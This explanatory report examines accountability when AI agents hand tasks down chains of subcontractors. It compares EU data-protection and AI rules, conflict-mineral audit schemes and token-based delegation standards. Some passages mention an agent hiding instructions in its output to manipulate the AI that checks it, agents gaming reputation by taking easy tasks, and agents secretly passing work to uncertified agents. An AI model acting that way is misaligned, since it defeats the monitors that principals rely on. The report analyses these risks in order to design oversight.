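If P is the controller and A its processor, A needs P's written permission before it passes personal data to B. P can approve B specifically or give A general permission to use other processors, in which case A must tell P about any planned addition or replacement so that P can object. A must bind B by contract to the same data protection duties that A owes P, and if B fails to meet them, A remains fully liable to P. The same duties apply when B brings in C. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that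 controllers should have the identity of every processor in the chain readily available, so P could not excuse itself by saying it didn't know about C.

But Article 28 covers only personal data, and a record about a company may contain little of it. The article also covers only businesses that act on someone else's behalf. D probably decides for itself which records to collect and sell, which would make it a controller and end the chain of permissions at C.

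Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act since January 2025. Additional rules from that year cover subcontracting by technology providers that support a critical or important function. If P were a bank, it would have to assess beforehand whether A can choose and monitor subcontractors properly. A would have to announce important changes early enough for P to object, and P could end the contract if A went ahead anyway. An article in the financial regulators' draft would also have made banks monitor the whole chain of subcontractors, but the European Commission rejected it in January 2025 because it went beyond the powers in the Act.

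Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to have a written agreement with the suppliers of the tools, services and components in it. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the law. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models. Another company can take over the provider's duties by putting its own name on the system or substantially modifying it. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and a system that vets business suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

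### Subcontractors chosen during the task

All three sets of rules work best when someone can list the subcontractors before the work begins. But B's coordinator might choose C half a second after a request arrives, then choose a different specialist for the next request. Contracts for online services often give customers a few weeks' notice of a new subcontractor, but that doesn't help when the task takes ten seconds.

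The consent requirement would no longer work after this change, but A would still be liable under Article 28 for B's failures, because that liability doesn't depend on when A chose B. The duty to pass on the same terms could also still apply if a shared platform made every agent accept them on joining, though an agent on the open web may not have accepted any terms.

One way to save it is for P or A to approve a pool of, say, forty specialists in advance, from which B's coordinator can choose freely during the task. This fits the existing rules well, but it shuts out new companies and favours large ones. The pool also has to cover the specialists' own subcontractors, since approving C helps little if C can then send the work to anyone.

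P could instead approve conditions, for example that a specialist is based in the EU and always returns the date of a record. Software can check such conditions almost instantly. But the GDPR requires notice of particular companies, so A might also have to send each name to P's software and wait one second for an objection. It is an open legal question whether one second gives P a real opportunity to object.

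Yearly checks have a similar problem, since many of the agents a company examines may no longer exist. A could still investigate how B chooses. It might take a random sample of B's past handovers and count how many of the specialists' answers came without a date. If 5% of the answers were undated, a sample of 60 would contain at least one undated answer about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A could then judge whether B's method is sound without knowing whom B will hire next.

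The American presumption suggests another approach, which needs no advance list. Before paying, A's assistant could demand the record's date and the name of every company that had worked on the vetting. Withholding payment would work like stopping goods at the border, and would give B, C and D a reason to keep good records. As with goods, honest companies with poor records would lose business, and dishonest ones might fabricate theirs.

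Governments have begun to publish guidance for agents, but it is mostly voluntary so far. Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help end users act responsibly. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework also applies to organisations that use other companies' agents, and these organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

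Those who delegate can limit the risks in advance even when nobody knows who the subcontractors will be. If A's assistant had been allowed to pay a new supplier no more than 2,000 euros until the first delivery arrived, P would have lost 2,000 euros instead of 40,000, whichever specialist B had picked. Personal data is harder to protect this way, because C can leak everything it has received at once.

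## Relying on an intermediary to vouch for the next tier

A company that can't check its distant suppliers can rely on somebody closer to them. A phone brand trusts an auditor who has visited the smelter, the smelter trusts a tag tied to a bag of ore at the mine, and A trusts B's word that C's specialist did its job. The audit, the tag and B's word are all attestations, statements in which one party vouches for another's work or conduct. Attestations let a company make claims about suppliers it has never met, but an attestation is only as reliable as whoever makes it.

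### Why the checks concentrate on smelters

The metal in a phone comes from many mines and passes through many factories, but only a limited number of smelters and refiners process it in between. GAO calls them a "choke point", meaning a stage with few firms through which most of a supply passes. One visit to a smelter covers every brand that uses its metal. The smelter is also close to the last place to ask where the ore came from, because smelting mixes it with ore from other mines.

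*Supply Chain Governance at a Distance*, by Sarfaty and Deberdt, describes the leading audit programme, which is run by the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI). This industry association had more than 500 member companies by June 2026, according to Gabos's *The Responsible Minerals Initiative* (2026). A smelter that commits to an audit counts as "active". An outside auditor then examines how it manages its purchasing and where it buys, and a smelter that passes becomes "conformant". About 220 smelters across five minerals were conformant in 2023. An audit cost $5,800 on average in 2019, too little to pay for many days of an auditor's time.

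The phone brand collects smelter names through its supplier questionnaires and compares them with the RMI's list. GAO estimates that 79% of companies that filed in 2023 used data from an audit programme in this way, and that 42% reported how many of their smelters were conformant.

Some smelters have left the programmes, arguing that they don't need an audit because the American rule doesn't apply to many of their direct buyers. One brand told GAO that it had dropped every smelter that didn't conform, but someone else in the industry thought that buyers were putting less pressure on smelters than before.

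Smelters treat the countries they buy from as a trade secret, so some programmes reveal only whether a smelter's sources are high-risk or low-risk, and others publish one combined list of countries for all their smelters. A brand can therefore learn that its smelter passed without learning where the ore came from. This helps explain why 62% of the companies that did due diligence still couldn't determine the origin of their minerals.

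A pass is easy to overestimate. GAO writes that the programmes give companies "reasonable assurance" that a smelter's metal did not finance armed groups, but the RMI's standard for tin and tantalum has a disclaimer that the process does not "determine that material at the auditee is conflict-free". The European Union relies on these audits too. In *First supply chain due diligence scheme recognised under Conflict Minerals Regulation* (2025), the European Commission announced that it had accepted the RMI's programme as equivalent to the EU's requirements.

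### Tags for the stretch back to the mine

An auditor at a smelter in China can't see a mine in Congo, so the smelter needs evidence from further down the chain. For tin, tantalum and tungsten, this often comes from a "bag-and-tag" scheme:

1. Inspectors visit a mine and confirm that no armed group controls it.
2. Someone puts the ore into a bag at the mine and attaches a tag that identifies it.
3. The tag and its paperwork stay with the ore through traders until export.
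4. The smelter shows this information to its auditor.

The tag identifies the bag, so a tagging scheme has to prevent people from filling a tagged bag with other ore. ITSCI, the best-known scheme, hands out tags in Rwanda every two weeks and bases the number on how much each mine could plausibly produce. If it overestimates a mine's output, there will be spare tags that could be used on other ore.

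The first step, inspecting the mines, is also hard. A Congolese official told GAO that inspection teams had reached only about two-thirds of the country's small-scale mines between 2017 and 2021. Many of the mines are remote and dangerous to visit.

The schemes seem to have done some good. GAO cites a 2020 study in which households near mines with tagging reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers and more frequent visits from state mining officials, although they did not feel any safer. In 2025, ITSCI logged 184 incidents involving misused tags or implausible amounts of ore, and rated 44 of them high-risk. These records show that ITSCI looks for fraud, but not how much it misses.

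### The dispute over ITSCI

The campaign group Global Witness thinks ITSCI misses a great deal. *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022) estimates that in early 2021, about 80% of the tagged minerals in one sector of South Kivu and 90% in another came from illicit sources. Global Witness compared the volumes entering the scheme with what officials and people in the industry thought the mines could produce. The test is sensible, but its result depends on guesses about the output of small mines. ITSCI (2022) called many of the group's allegations false and unsubstantiated, though it acknowledged incidents in which people had tagged minerals of unknown origin.

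A second investigation, *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (2026), republished by the news site allAfrica, traces coltan, the ore of tantalum, from the Congolese mines around Rubaya that the rebel group M23 seized in April 2024. Global Witness says that traders smuggle the ore into Rwanda, mix it with local ore and export much of it with ITSCI papers that label it Rwandan. Seven companies exported 85% of Rwanda's coltan, and Global Witness concluded from interviews with smugglers that at least five of the seven buy conflict coltan. According to *Apple, Microsoft, Sony and others linked to conflict coltan*, a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, all eight smelters that processed Rwandan coltan had passed the RMI's audits.

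ITSCI (2026) replied that Global Witness had not linked any specific shipment to conflict financing, had relied heavily on old claims, and had wrongly treated all growth in Rwandan exports as smuggling. ITSCI had suspended four of the exporters named in the investigation. It also said it was not the dominant scheme in Rwanda, since other schemes traced most of the country's tin and tungsten ore.

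A rough comparison using ITSCI's own figures puts 1,226 tonnes of Rwanda's 2025 coltan exports outside the scheme. ITSCI traced 2,038 tonnes, while other countries recorded importing 3,264 tonnes. Global Witness quotes a United Nations estimate that smugglers have brought more than 120 tonnes a month from Rubaya into Rwanda since April 2024, or at least 1,440 tonnes a year.

1,440 − 1,226 = 214 tonnes

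So even if every tonne outside ITSCI was smuggled, some 200 tonnes of smuggled ore must have gone through ITSCI. This assumes that the UN estimate holds for 2025 and that the ore left Rwanda in recorded trade that year rather than being stockpiled. Still, it is hard to believe that the ITSCI chain was completely free of smuggled ore, and GAO notes that UN experts have separately found smugglers misusing tagging documents.

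The organisations that vouch for minerals don't fully trust one another. In *RMI Update on ITSCI Recognition and Great Lakes Region Due Diligence*, the RMI declined to recognise ITSCI because ITSCI had not adequately answered questions about the escalating conflict. ITSCI says it had paused the recognition process itself in December 2023. In its reply to the new allegations, *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026), the RMI points to three years of extra guidance for smelters and auditors, training and quality checks. Two months earlier, in Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Responsible Minerals Initiative Re. Advancing Transparency* (2026), campaign groups had asked the RMI for stronger transparency requirements.

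### The "ethic of detachment"

ITSCI also said in its reply that it does not certify minerals and that companies using its information remain responsible for their own due diligence. The RMI has a similar disclaimer, and the phone brand points to the RMI's list. No one in the chain has promised that the metal is clean, though each has done a recognised piece of work.

Sarfaty and Deberdt call this kind of arrangement an "ethic of detachment", a phrase from earlier work by Cross. They argue that checklists and audits let companies appear close to their suppliers while separating themselves from any obligation to them. They interviewed RMI staff, company representatives and independent members of its committees, and took part in the RMI's work. One of the two had worked with the RMI as a researcher and consultant, and so knew the organisation well but was not fully independent of it.

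Sarfaty and Deberdt concentrate on the Risk Readiness Assessment, a questionnaire that Apple first developed and 366 companies were using by the end of 2021. On human rights, a company chooses between "does not meet", "partially meets" and "fully meets". To answer "fully meets", it has to commit publicly to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights and publish its performance against that commitment every year. Sarfaty and Deberdt object that a company could do this without putting the principles into practice, and that nobody independent checks the answer.

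Even so, 62% of the questionnaire's users in 2017 chose one of the two lower answers for human rights. Sarfaty and Deberdt conclude that companies fail to meet even a low standard, but the result also suggests that many companies answered candidly. Sarfaty and Deberdt's complaint about unchecked answers applies only to the questionnaire, since an outside auditor examines the smelters. Their study is stronger evidence about who writes the rules than about what happens at mines.

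### A certificate three weeks old

In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a respected international standard for working conditions, including fire safety. The Italian company RINA had issued the certificate, but a Pakistani firm had done the inspection for RINA.

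Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of the workers. A Pakistani court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire. No inspector could have foreseen the arson, but a safety inspection is meant to check whether people can escape a fire, whatever its cause.

The factory's main customer was the German discount chain KiK. Three parties stood between KiK and the factory floor: an organisation that wrote the standard, a company that issued certificates, and a subcontractor that visited the building. The certificate itself came from a chain of delegation, and KiK could see only the last document.

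### When B vouches for C

Tomašev and colleagues propose much the same arrangement for agents. Since A has no contract with C, B monitors C and writes a short report, for example that the sub-task is complete, has a quality score of 0.87 and took five hours of computing time. B signs the report cryptographically and sends it to A. When the work is finished, B also passes on a signed statement from C. A checks how well B monitors C rather than monitoring C directly, and a trusted third party certifies B's methods.

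The signature proves that the report came from B and that nobody has changed it since. (Tamper-evident logs offer similar protection for a whole history of events.) The signature doesn't prove that the report is true. In the payment example, B could have signed a report that C's identity check was complete, with a score of 0.95, and A would have confirmed the signature and paid the fraudster.

For the arrangement to work, B has to be competent, honest and properly certified. The mineral trade gives reasons to worry about all three.

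How well B can check C's work depends partly on what B can see. The auditors who passed those eight smelters may have done careful work, but if somebody attaches a Rwandan tag to Congolese ore, all the later paperwork will be consistent with the false tag. B has the same problem if it checks C's answer against the record C used, since the two can match even when the record is wrong. Checking an agent's work also carries a risk that checking ore doesn't, because the agent could hide instructions in its work to manipulate the AI that checks it, as Tomašev and colleagues warn.

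B may have a financial reason to hide C's faults, since reporting them means paying someone else to redo the work. Exporters who buy smuggled ore have a similar reason to tag it as legitimate. Suspending exporters may not solve the problem, because three of those that ITSCI suspended joined another scheme. B could likewise move to a more lenient certifier. B's reputation may not be a reliable guide for A either because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks.

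The weakness in certification that the Karachi fire exposed is worse for agents, because B's company can replace the model behind its coordinator overnight and keep the certificate, while a factory takes months to rebuild.

Some tasks don't need this much trust. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that C could supply a cryptographic proof that it ran a particular program correctly, without revealing the data. This would rule out some kinds of cheating, but it would not have helped P, because C could have proved that it matched the supplier's name to a record correctly even though the record was three years old.

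### How many faults get through

A can recheck some of B's reports itself. Suppose C makes 1,000 faulty identity checks, and B misses 10% of them, or 100. A rechecks a random tenth of the reports that B approves, which will include about 10 of those 100 faults, and catches 90% of the faults it looks at, so 9. The other 91 get through:

share of faults that pass = 0.10 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.90) = 9.1%

The rechecking has lowered the share only from 10% to 9.1%, and it takes a lot of work. If C gave 20,000 answers in total and B raised no false alarms, B approved 19,100 of them, and A has to recheck 1,910 to find 9 faults.

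A can do better by choosing which reports to recheck. Suppose a tenth of the reports concern large payments, these payments make up 70% of the money, and faults are equally common in payments of every size. If A rechecks only the reports on large payments, then for the same amount of work, the share of money behind C's faulty checks that gets through falls from 10% to 3.7%, or 0.10 × (1 − 0.70 × 0.90).

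These figures assume that A is just as likely to catch a fault that B has missed as any other fault. If both run on the same model, they may overlook the same things:

| How well A catches what B missed | A rechecks a tenth | A rechecks everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of it | 9.1% pass | 1% pass |
| 45% of it | 9.6% pass | 5.5% pass |
| None of it, because they miss the same faults | 10% pass | 10% pass |

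If A and B have identical blind spots, A could recheck every report and never find a fault that B missed. A's only job in this arrangement is to judge B's monitoring, but it would wrongly conclude that B never misses a fault and might reasonably decide to stop checking.

Tomašev and colleagues call the broader danger "cognitive monoculture", in which so many agents depend on a few models that they fail together. Choosing different models for A and B should help, but companies that train on similar data may produce models with similar weaknesses. A could also keep a small set of cases with known answers, including some outdated records, and mix them into B's work. Comparing B's answers with the known ones would reveal its mistakes on those cases, whatever model A used.

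### Looking for a choke point

If agents had an equivalent of the smelter, a few good auditors could cover most chains. A choke point is useful only if it is hard to avoid and the evidence reaches it intact.

Companies that provide the underlying models could serve as intermediaries. There are few large ones, and the provider behind C's specialist would have processed both the dated record and the answer "match", so it would have had the evidence that everyone after C lacked. But it wouldn't have known that 40,000 euros depended on the answer, and C's customers may not want it to inspect their data. C could also avoid the check by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

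Agent registries would list each agent's skills, past work and availability, and could refuse agents that fail an audit. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries would scale, and prefer many separate markets where agents bid for tasks. So far, few agents advertise themselves publicly. Like the smelters that departed, agents would have little reason to stay listed if their customers didn't insist on it. A registry would also check C's agent before the task, when nobody has seen the record that C will use.

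Payment networks look more promising for P. Its 40,000 euros had to pass through a bank or a similar institution, and banks already have to check for fraud and money laundering. A network could hold large payments to new suppliers until it receives dated evidence, without needing to know anything about B, C or D. But this helps only when a payment is involved, and if C leaks someone's personal data, there may be no payment to stop.

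Any choke point also gives whoever controls it a great deal of power. In an *Official Statement*, Fehling, the president of a tantalum industry body, describes uncertainty over audits after Chinese authorities announced counter-sanctions. Concerns about the RMI's parent organisation led the RMI to adopt interim measures for its assessments of facilities in China, where most of Rwanda's coltan goes. A political dispute can therefore disrupt checks for the whole industry.

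Chains of agents may have no true equivalent of the smelter. Ore loses its identity mainly when it melts, so auditors know to inspect smelters. In a chain of agents, evidence can disappear at any handover where an agent replaces a document with a verdict. In the payment example this happened at C, but in the next task it could happen at B or at a newly created agent.

### Rating a chain by its weakest member

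A platform could require a certificate from every agent instead of checking one stage. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes a system in which an agent's certificate determines what it may do and how large its budget is. An agent at the lowest level can carry out small pre-approved tasks, while agents at higher levels can negotiate contracts or delegate to other agents. The budget increases with each level.

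Three tests decide the level. They measure whether the agent keeps to its instructions when it has less context to work with, whether it resists invented facts, and whether it responds properly to pressure in ethical dilemmas. The lowest result counts, so an agent can't make up for ignoring instructions by being good at spotting lies. Baxi applies the same rule to a chain:

level of the chain = lowest level of any agent in it

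Suppose A and B are at level 4, C is at level 2 and D is at level 3. The chain is at level 2, the lowest of the four. If a 40,000-euro payment requires level 3, the chain can't make it unless B replaces C with a specialist at level 3 or higher. This rule prevents what Baxi calls "tier laundering", in which a highly rated agent takes on a task and quietly hands it to an unqualified one.

Baxi also tries to stop certificates from going stale. Any change to the model cancels the certificate, agents face random re-audits, and their scores shrink over time:

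score now = score when tested × e^(−λt)

Here t is the time since the test and λ sets how fast the score falls. If λ is 0.02 per month, an agent that scored 0.90 drops below a threshold of 0.80 after about six months and has to retake the test. At least three judges, running on different kinds of models, would score each audit. Baxi would replace judges that almost always agree with the others, since they add little. These rules directly address the overnight model swap and some of the danger of shared blind spots.

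No one has tested the proposal in a real or simulated market, and it covers only tasks that software can check. Someone would also have to set the thresholds, and Baxi concedes that powerful companies might capture whoever does.

A more basic problem with taking the minimum is that it ignores how small errors add up along a chain, as they do when agents relay answers. With a 5% error rate at each step, a chain of ten agents gets everything right only about 60% of the time, yet receives the same rating as a single agent. A platform could fix this by requiring a higher rating for longer chains.

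The tests also don't cover the evidence used in a particular task. Even if all four agents in the payment example had held excellent certificates, D's data agent could have followed instructions perfectly, rejected every invented fact and still returned an old record, because that was the record it had.

Finally, the rating covers only declared agents. Baxi proves that a group of agents can't raise its level by routing work among its members, but the proof assumes that every member appears in the chain. If C secretly uses an uncertified agent in place of D, as garment factories did with unlisted workshops, the chain keeps its rating. Baxi requires agents to record each delegation, so the rating is only as reliable as those records.

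## Records of who authorised whom

After the fraud, B might say that it gave the identity check to C, and C might say that it has never heard of P. A delegation record can settle this kind of dispute, because it is evidence of who passed which task, and which permissions, to whom. For the handover from B to C, it would need at least these entries:

| Entry | Handover from B to C |
|---|---|
| Principal | Firm P |
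| Delegator | B's coordinator |
| Recipient | C's specialist |
| Task | Check the supplier's identity |
| Permissions | Read the supplier's name and registration number, query company registers |
| Limits | No payments, and no passing on the work except to one data provider |
| Expiry | Five minutes after the handover |

Without the first entry, anyone tracing the chain back from C would get only as far as B. The limits also need to be recorded, because otherwise nobody could later show that C had no right to send the whole check to someone cheaper.

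### Proving that an agent acts for someone

The best-known proposal for such records is "authenticated delegation". *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines this as delegation in which an outsider can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person gave the agent the permissions it needs.

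South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose three linked tokens in *Position*, a later version of the paper. A token is a small digital document that a service checks before it grants a request. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends. It contains fingerprints of the other two tokens, so that nobody can attach the permission to a different agent. It can also include an address where services log the agent's actions.

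The agent's token can list what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every file, including a video it can't process, and the agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone. If the credentials had listed this limitation, the portal could have prompted a human to watch the video.

South and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme adds work for small developers and could give large identity providers such as Google even more data about what people do. The scheme also deals mainly with the first handover, from a person to an agent, whereas P's problem starts at the second.

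### A token that contains its own history

A standard for longer chains has existed since 2020. It builds on OAuth, the system that lets one app use your account in another without learning your password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, describe how a service can trade one token for another. If all four companies used it, the last handover in the payment example would go like this:

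1. C's specialist holds a token that lets it act for P.
2. It sends the token to an authorization server, a service that issues tokens, and asks for one that it can use at D.
3. The server checks the old token and C's identity, then issues a new token that is valid only at D.
4. C's specialist shows the new token to D's data agent.

In simplified form, the new token would contain:

```
issuer:      authorization server
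audience:    D
subject:     P
scope:       read one company record
expires:     10:05
actor:       C
  actor:     B
    actor:   A
```

The subject is the party everyone is acting for. The outermost actor is the one using the token now, and each earlier actor is nested one level deeper. If D passed the query to a fifth company, D would become the outermost actor and C would move one level deeper.

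This covers most of the table above, but the standard has no field for the task, so "vet this supplier" would need an extra field. The server can also omit the actors. If it includes them, it vouches for the whole list, and A and B need not have signed their own entries. The history is therefore another attestation whose value depends on the server.

D can't make much use of the history either. Under the standard, D is supposed to base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, C, and to treat earlier actors as information only. It isn't supposed to refuse the request because of B, even if it has good reason to distrust B.

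### What disappears when B uses its own name

B could skip all this and call C as an ordinary customer. C would then do the same with D. Alternatively, each agent could use P's own login, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. D's records would look very different in each case:

| How the request reaches D | Who appears in D's records |
|---|---|
| With nested actors | P, A, B and C |
| Each company uses its own name | C |
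| Every agent uses P's login | P |

If each company uses its own name, P has to ask A, A has to ask B, and B has to search its files for the right request to C. If B sent C 300 identity checks in the same minute and C kept no reference numbers, it may be impossible to tell which one was for P. With impersonation, by contrast, it looks as if P did everything itself. Services today often log an agent's action as though the user had taken it, according to South (2025) in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in online.

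A request that leaves out P's name may also leave out P's conditions. If P had told A to keep its data inside the European Union, C could not tell this from a request that mentions only B. Bucci and Lu argue that the terms of a delegation should be passed on with it, because otherwise the next system may allow things that the principal never intended.

Even companies that use the standard create a token only when someone asks for one. If D sells company records to anybody who pays, C needs no authority from P to buy one. The payment example could then involve only one token from P, the one that allowed A to pay.

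### Who gets to see the chain

A tag on a bag of ore travels towards the buyer, but a token travels away from the principal, P. D can read the names of P, A, B and C, while P knows only A. Token exchange lets D know who is asking, but it doesn't let P know who did the work. For that, P would need access to the server's log, or a receipt from each agent passed back up the chain.

South and colleagues describe how such a receipt could work. Alice, an agent that manages a project, asks Bob, an accounting agent, for financial data and explains in ordinary language what it may look at. Bob replies with a precise version of those permissions, such as read-only access to certain columns of one dataset, and can later provide a receipt of what it did and which data it used.

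Agent2Agent (A2A) doesn't require anything like this. It carries requests, progress messages and finished results, but its designers deliberately let agents work together without revealing their internal plans, memory or tools, so B can return "pass" to A without mentioning C. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that A2A standardises some broad permissions and how agents prove their identity to each other. That secures each link separately. An April draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) includes A2A systems among those where agents exchange tokens at every step without a standard way to preserve and check the path.

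B may have good reasons not to disclose that it uses C. A might bypass B and deal directly with C. Competitors could also use a list of B's suppliers to learn how B built its service, and attackers could use it to choose targets. P may want secrecy too. If P is checking a company it secretly plans to buy, the nested token would reveal P's interest to D.

The records can reveal less. Jones and colleagues recommend putting as little personal information as possible into a token, and allow a pseudonym for the user. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose six sets of rules in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a June version of the April draft. Some of these disclose the full chain, part of it or only an actor. But a partial chain may leave out the company P needs to find. As a compromise, the server could keep all the names and show them to P only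 after a loss. The companies would then have to trust whoever runs the server and agree on what counts as a loss.

### Giving each agent less than the last

P lets A vet the supplier and pay up to 40,000 euros. B needs permission to vet the supplier but not to pay it, and C needs permission only to check the supplier's identity. Security researchers call this narrowing of permissions "scope attenuation". If an attacker took over C's specialist, they could misuse an identity check but couldn't spend P's money.

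With token exchange, the server does the narrowing, because C has to ask for each new token and the server can refuse to grant more than the old one allowed. This keeps control in one place but slows down every handover. The OpenID Foundation's white paper also describes tokens called Macaroons and Biscuits, which an agent can narrow by itself without contacting a server. A Macaroon does this with a chain of cryptographic seals:

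first seal = f(secret key, original permission)

next seal = f(previous seal, added restriction)

B adds the restriction "identity checks only", calculates the next seal and gives C only that new seal. Nobody can run f backwards, so C can't recover the previous seal and remove the restriction, though it can add more. The service that issued the Macaroon knows the secret key, so it can repeat the calculation and check whether the seals match.

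Anyone who holds such a token can use it, so it doesn't need to name anyone. It can therefore limit C's permissions effectively but still be a poor record of how C got them.

Deciding how much C should be allowed to do is harder. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent often chooses its method while it works, and each method needs different permissions. An assistant writing a report might process the files itself or send them to an outside service, and permission to read a file doesn't include permission to share it. South and colleagues suggest that the user describe the limits in plain language, then approve the exact rules a language model produces from that description. This could work between P and A, but no user is present to approve the rules when B's coordinator hires C half a second later.

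*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, would require permissions to be narrowed each time one agent delegates to another. It goes further than token exchange by requiring services to check the whole delegation chain. Services could also refuse chains above a certain length.

### Taking a permission back

Suppose P becomes suspicious and cancels A's permission while C is still working. In token exchange, the new token has no firm link to the old one, so cancelling A's token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that B and C obtained from it, though a particular system may add this feature. South calls revocation in such chains a largely unsolved problem. It is worse for tokens that agents narrow themselves, because no server has a list of the copies.

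Short expiry times offer limited protection, because each agent in a chain may get a new token that outlasts the previous one. If A's token lasts from 10:00 to 10:05 and A hands over the work at the last moment, B might get a new five-minute token that lasts until 10:10. If B also waits until the end, C's token might last until 10:15. The server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the old one, but the standard doesn't require it to.

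At 20 requests a second, C could make 6,000 requests in the five minutes before its token expired. South therefore suggests limiting the number of uses as well. With a limit of ten, C could make at most ten requests after P decided to withdraw permission.

Cancelling too much is also a risk, because C may work for P both through B and through another coordinator that P still trusts. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that cancels a single link in the network of delegations and lets an agent keep its access as long as another valid path leads to it.

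No system can avoid every conflict over timing. Bucci and Lu note that P might revoke a permission while an agent is using it, so the rules should specify in advance whether the agent may finish the action. Revocation also can't undo earlier actions, so if C has already copied P's data, it still has the copy.

### Standards in late 2026

Current standards work reasonably well when one company runs all the agents and the server that issues their tokens. A, B, C and D have no common server, so their separate servers would have to recognise one another's tokens and pass the names of earlier actors from one company to the next. *AI Identity* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, and industry groups see the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to companies adopting agents.

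According to minutes from the IETF (2026), a participant at a meeting of its OAuth group on 1 June reported 32 drafts about agents and delegation in six months. The participant had asked Claude to find and evaluate them because there were too many for one person to read. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation, and the group still had to work out where they overlapped.

The drafts differ on how much is missing from existing standards. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors across different kinds of token. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the login company Okta, among others, proposes applying and extending existing standards instead of inventing new protocols. At another IETF meeting, on how agents communicate,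 one attendee asked what the gap was, and another doubted that the IETF was the right place to define such frameworks (IETF, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*). The drafts are individual proposals, which anyone can submit. A more official sign of interest is the OAuth group's proposed new charter, which includes agents that act across several organisations (IETF, *WG Review*).

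NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project, and NIST (2026) asked the public about matters such as auditing agents and preventing parties from denying what they did. The project would look at how to trace an agent's action back to the person who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. In late October, NIST was still publishing blog posts on design principles, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). So if P wants a record that covers all four companies today, it has to get them to agree on a format.

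### What a perfect record would prove

A good record would remove some excuses. After the Tazreen fire, Walmart and Sears said suppliers had sent work to the factory without permission. If A's handover to B included a limit on subdelegation, P could see whether B was allowed to use C, and B couldn't claim it hadn't been told about the limit.

But even if all four companies had kept perfect records and stayed within their permissions, P would still have lost 40,000 euros, and the records would have shown nothing wrong. A signed payment mandate wouldn't have prevented the loss either. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, P could sign a mandate to pay the first invoice if the supplier passed the vetting. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how such mandates are tied to the exact contents of a transaction, so A couldn't change the amount or the payee undetected. But the supplier had passed,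 so the mandate would have authorised the payment without any changes.

Bucci and Lu distinguish the right to do something from the ability to do it well. D's agent was authorised to return a record, but the record it returned was three years old. If C had consulted a second register without permission, it would have broken its terms, but it might have discovered that the supplier had closed and saved P's money.

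The record also doesn't identify the cause of the loss. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argue that an audit has to connect what the user wanted, who delegated what, what each agent was allowed to do and what it actually did. Tokens record the delegations and permissions, but action logs have to record what the agents did. C's token proves that a server allowed C to query D until 10:05, but not that C sent the query or that the date was still on the record when D's answer arrived.

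## Reconstructing what happened and which agent caused it

To learn what D sent back and what C did with it, P needs somebody to reconstruct events from the four companies' records. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ideas that people often confuse. Accountability, the goal, means an auditor can determine whether a system followed the rules and who is responsible if it didn't. Auditability means the system produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. Auditing is examining that evidence. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable, so P's chance of an answer depends largely on what A, B, C and D decided to log before the payment.

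### Five conditions for a sound verdict

The paper derives five conditions from what an auditor's verdict has to contain:

| Condition | Auditor's question | How the payment example could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | C's log shows a query to D but not the record that came back |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | The log omits that C tried another register first, got no reply and fell back on D |
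| Checkable policies | Did it follow the rules? | A rule limits the age of records, but no log contains the record's date |
| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | D's log names C and nobody before it |
| Untampered evidence | Can we trust the record? | C can edit its log after P complains |

Any one of these conditions can fail while the other four hold. A log can also mention every action and still be useless, so Nian and colleagues measure the first condition by both coverage (the share of actions logged) and fidelity (the share of needed facts recorded about each logged action). Suppose an auditor needs five facts about each of C's queries: who sent it, who received it, when, what it asked and what came back. If C logs every query but leaves out the reply, which is the part P cares about, its log has 100% coverage but only 80% fidelity.

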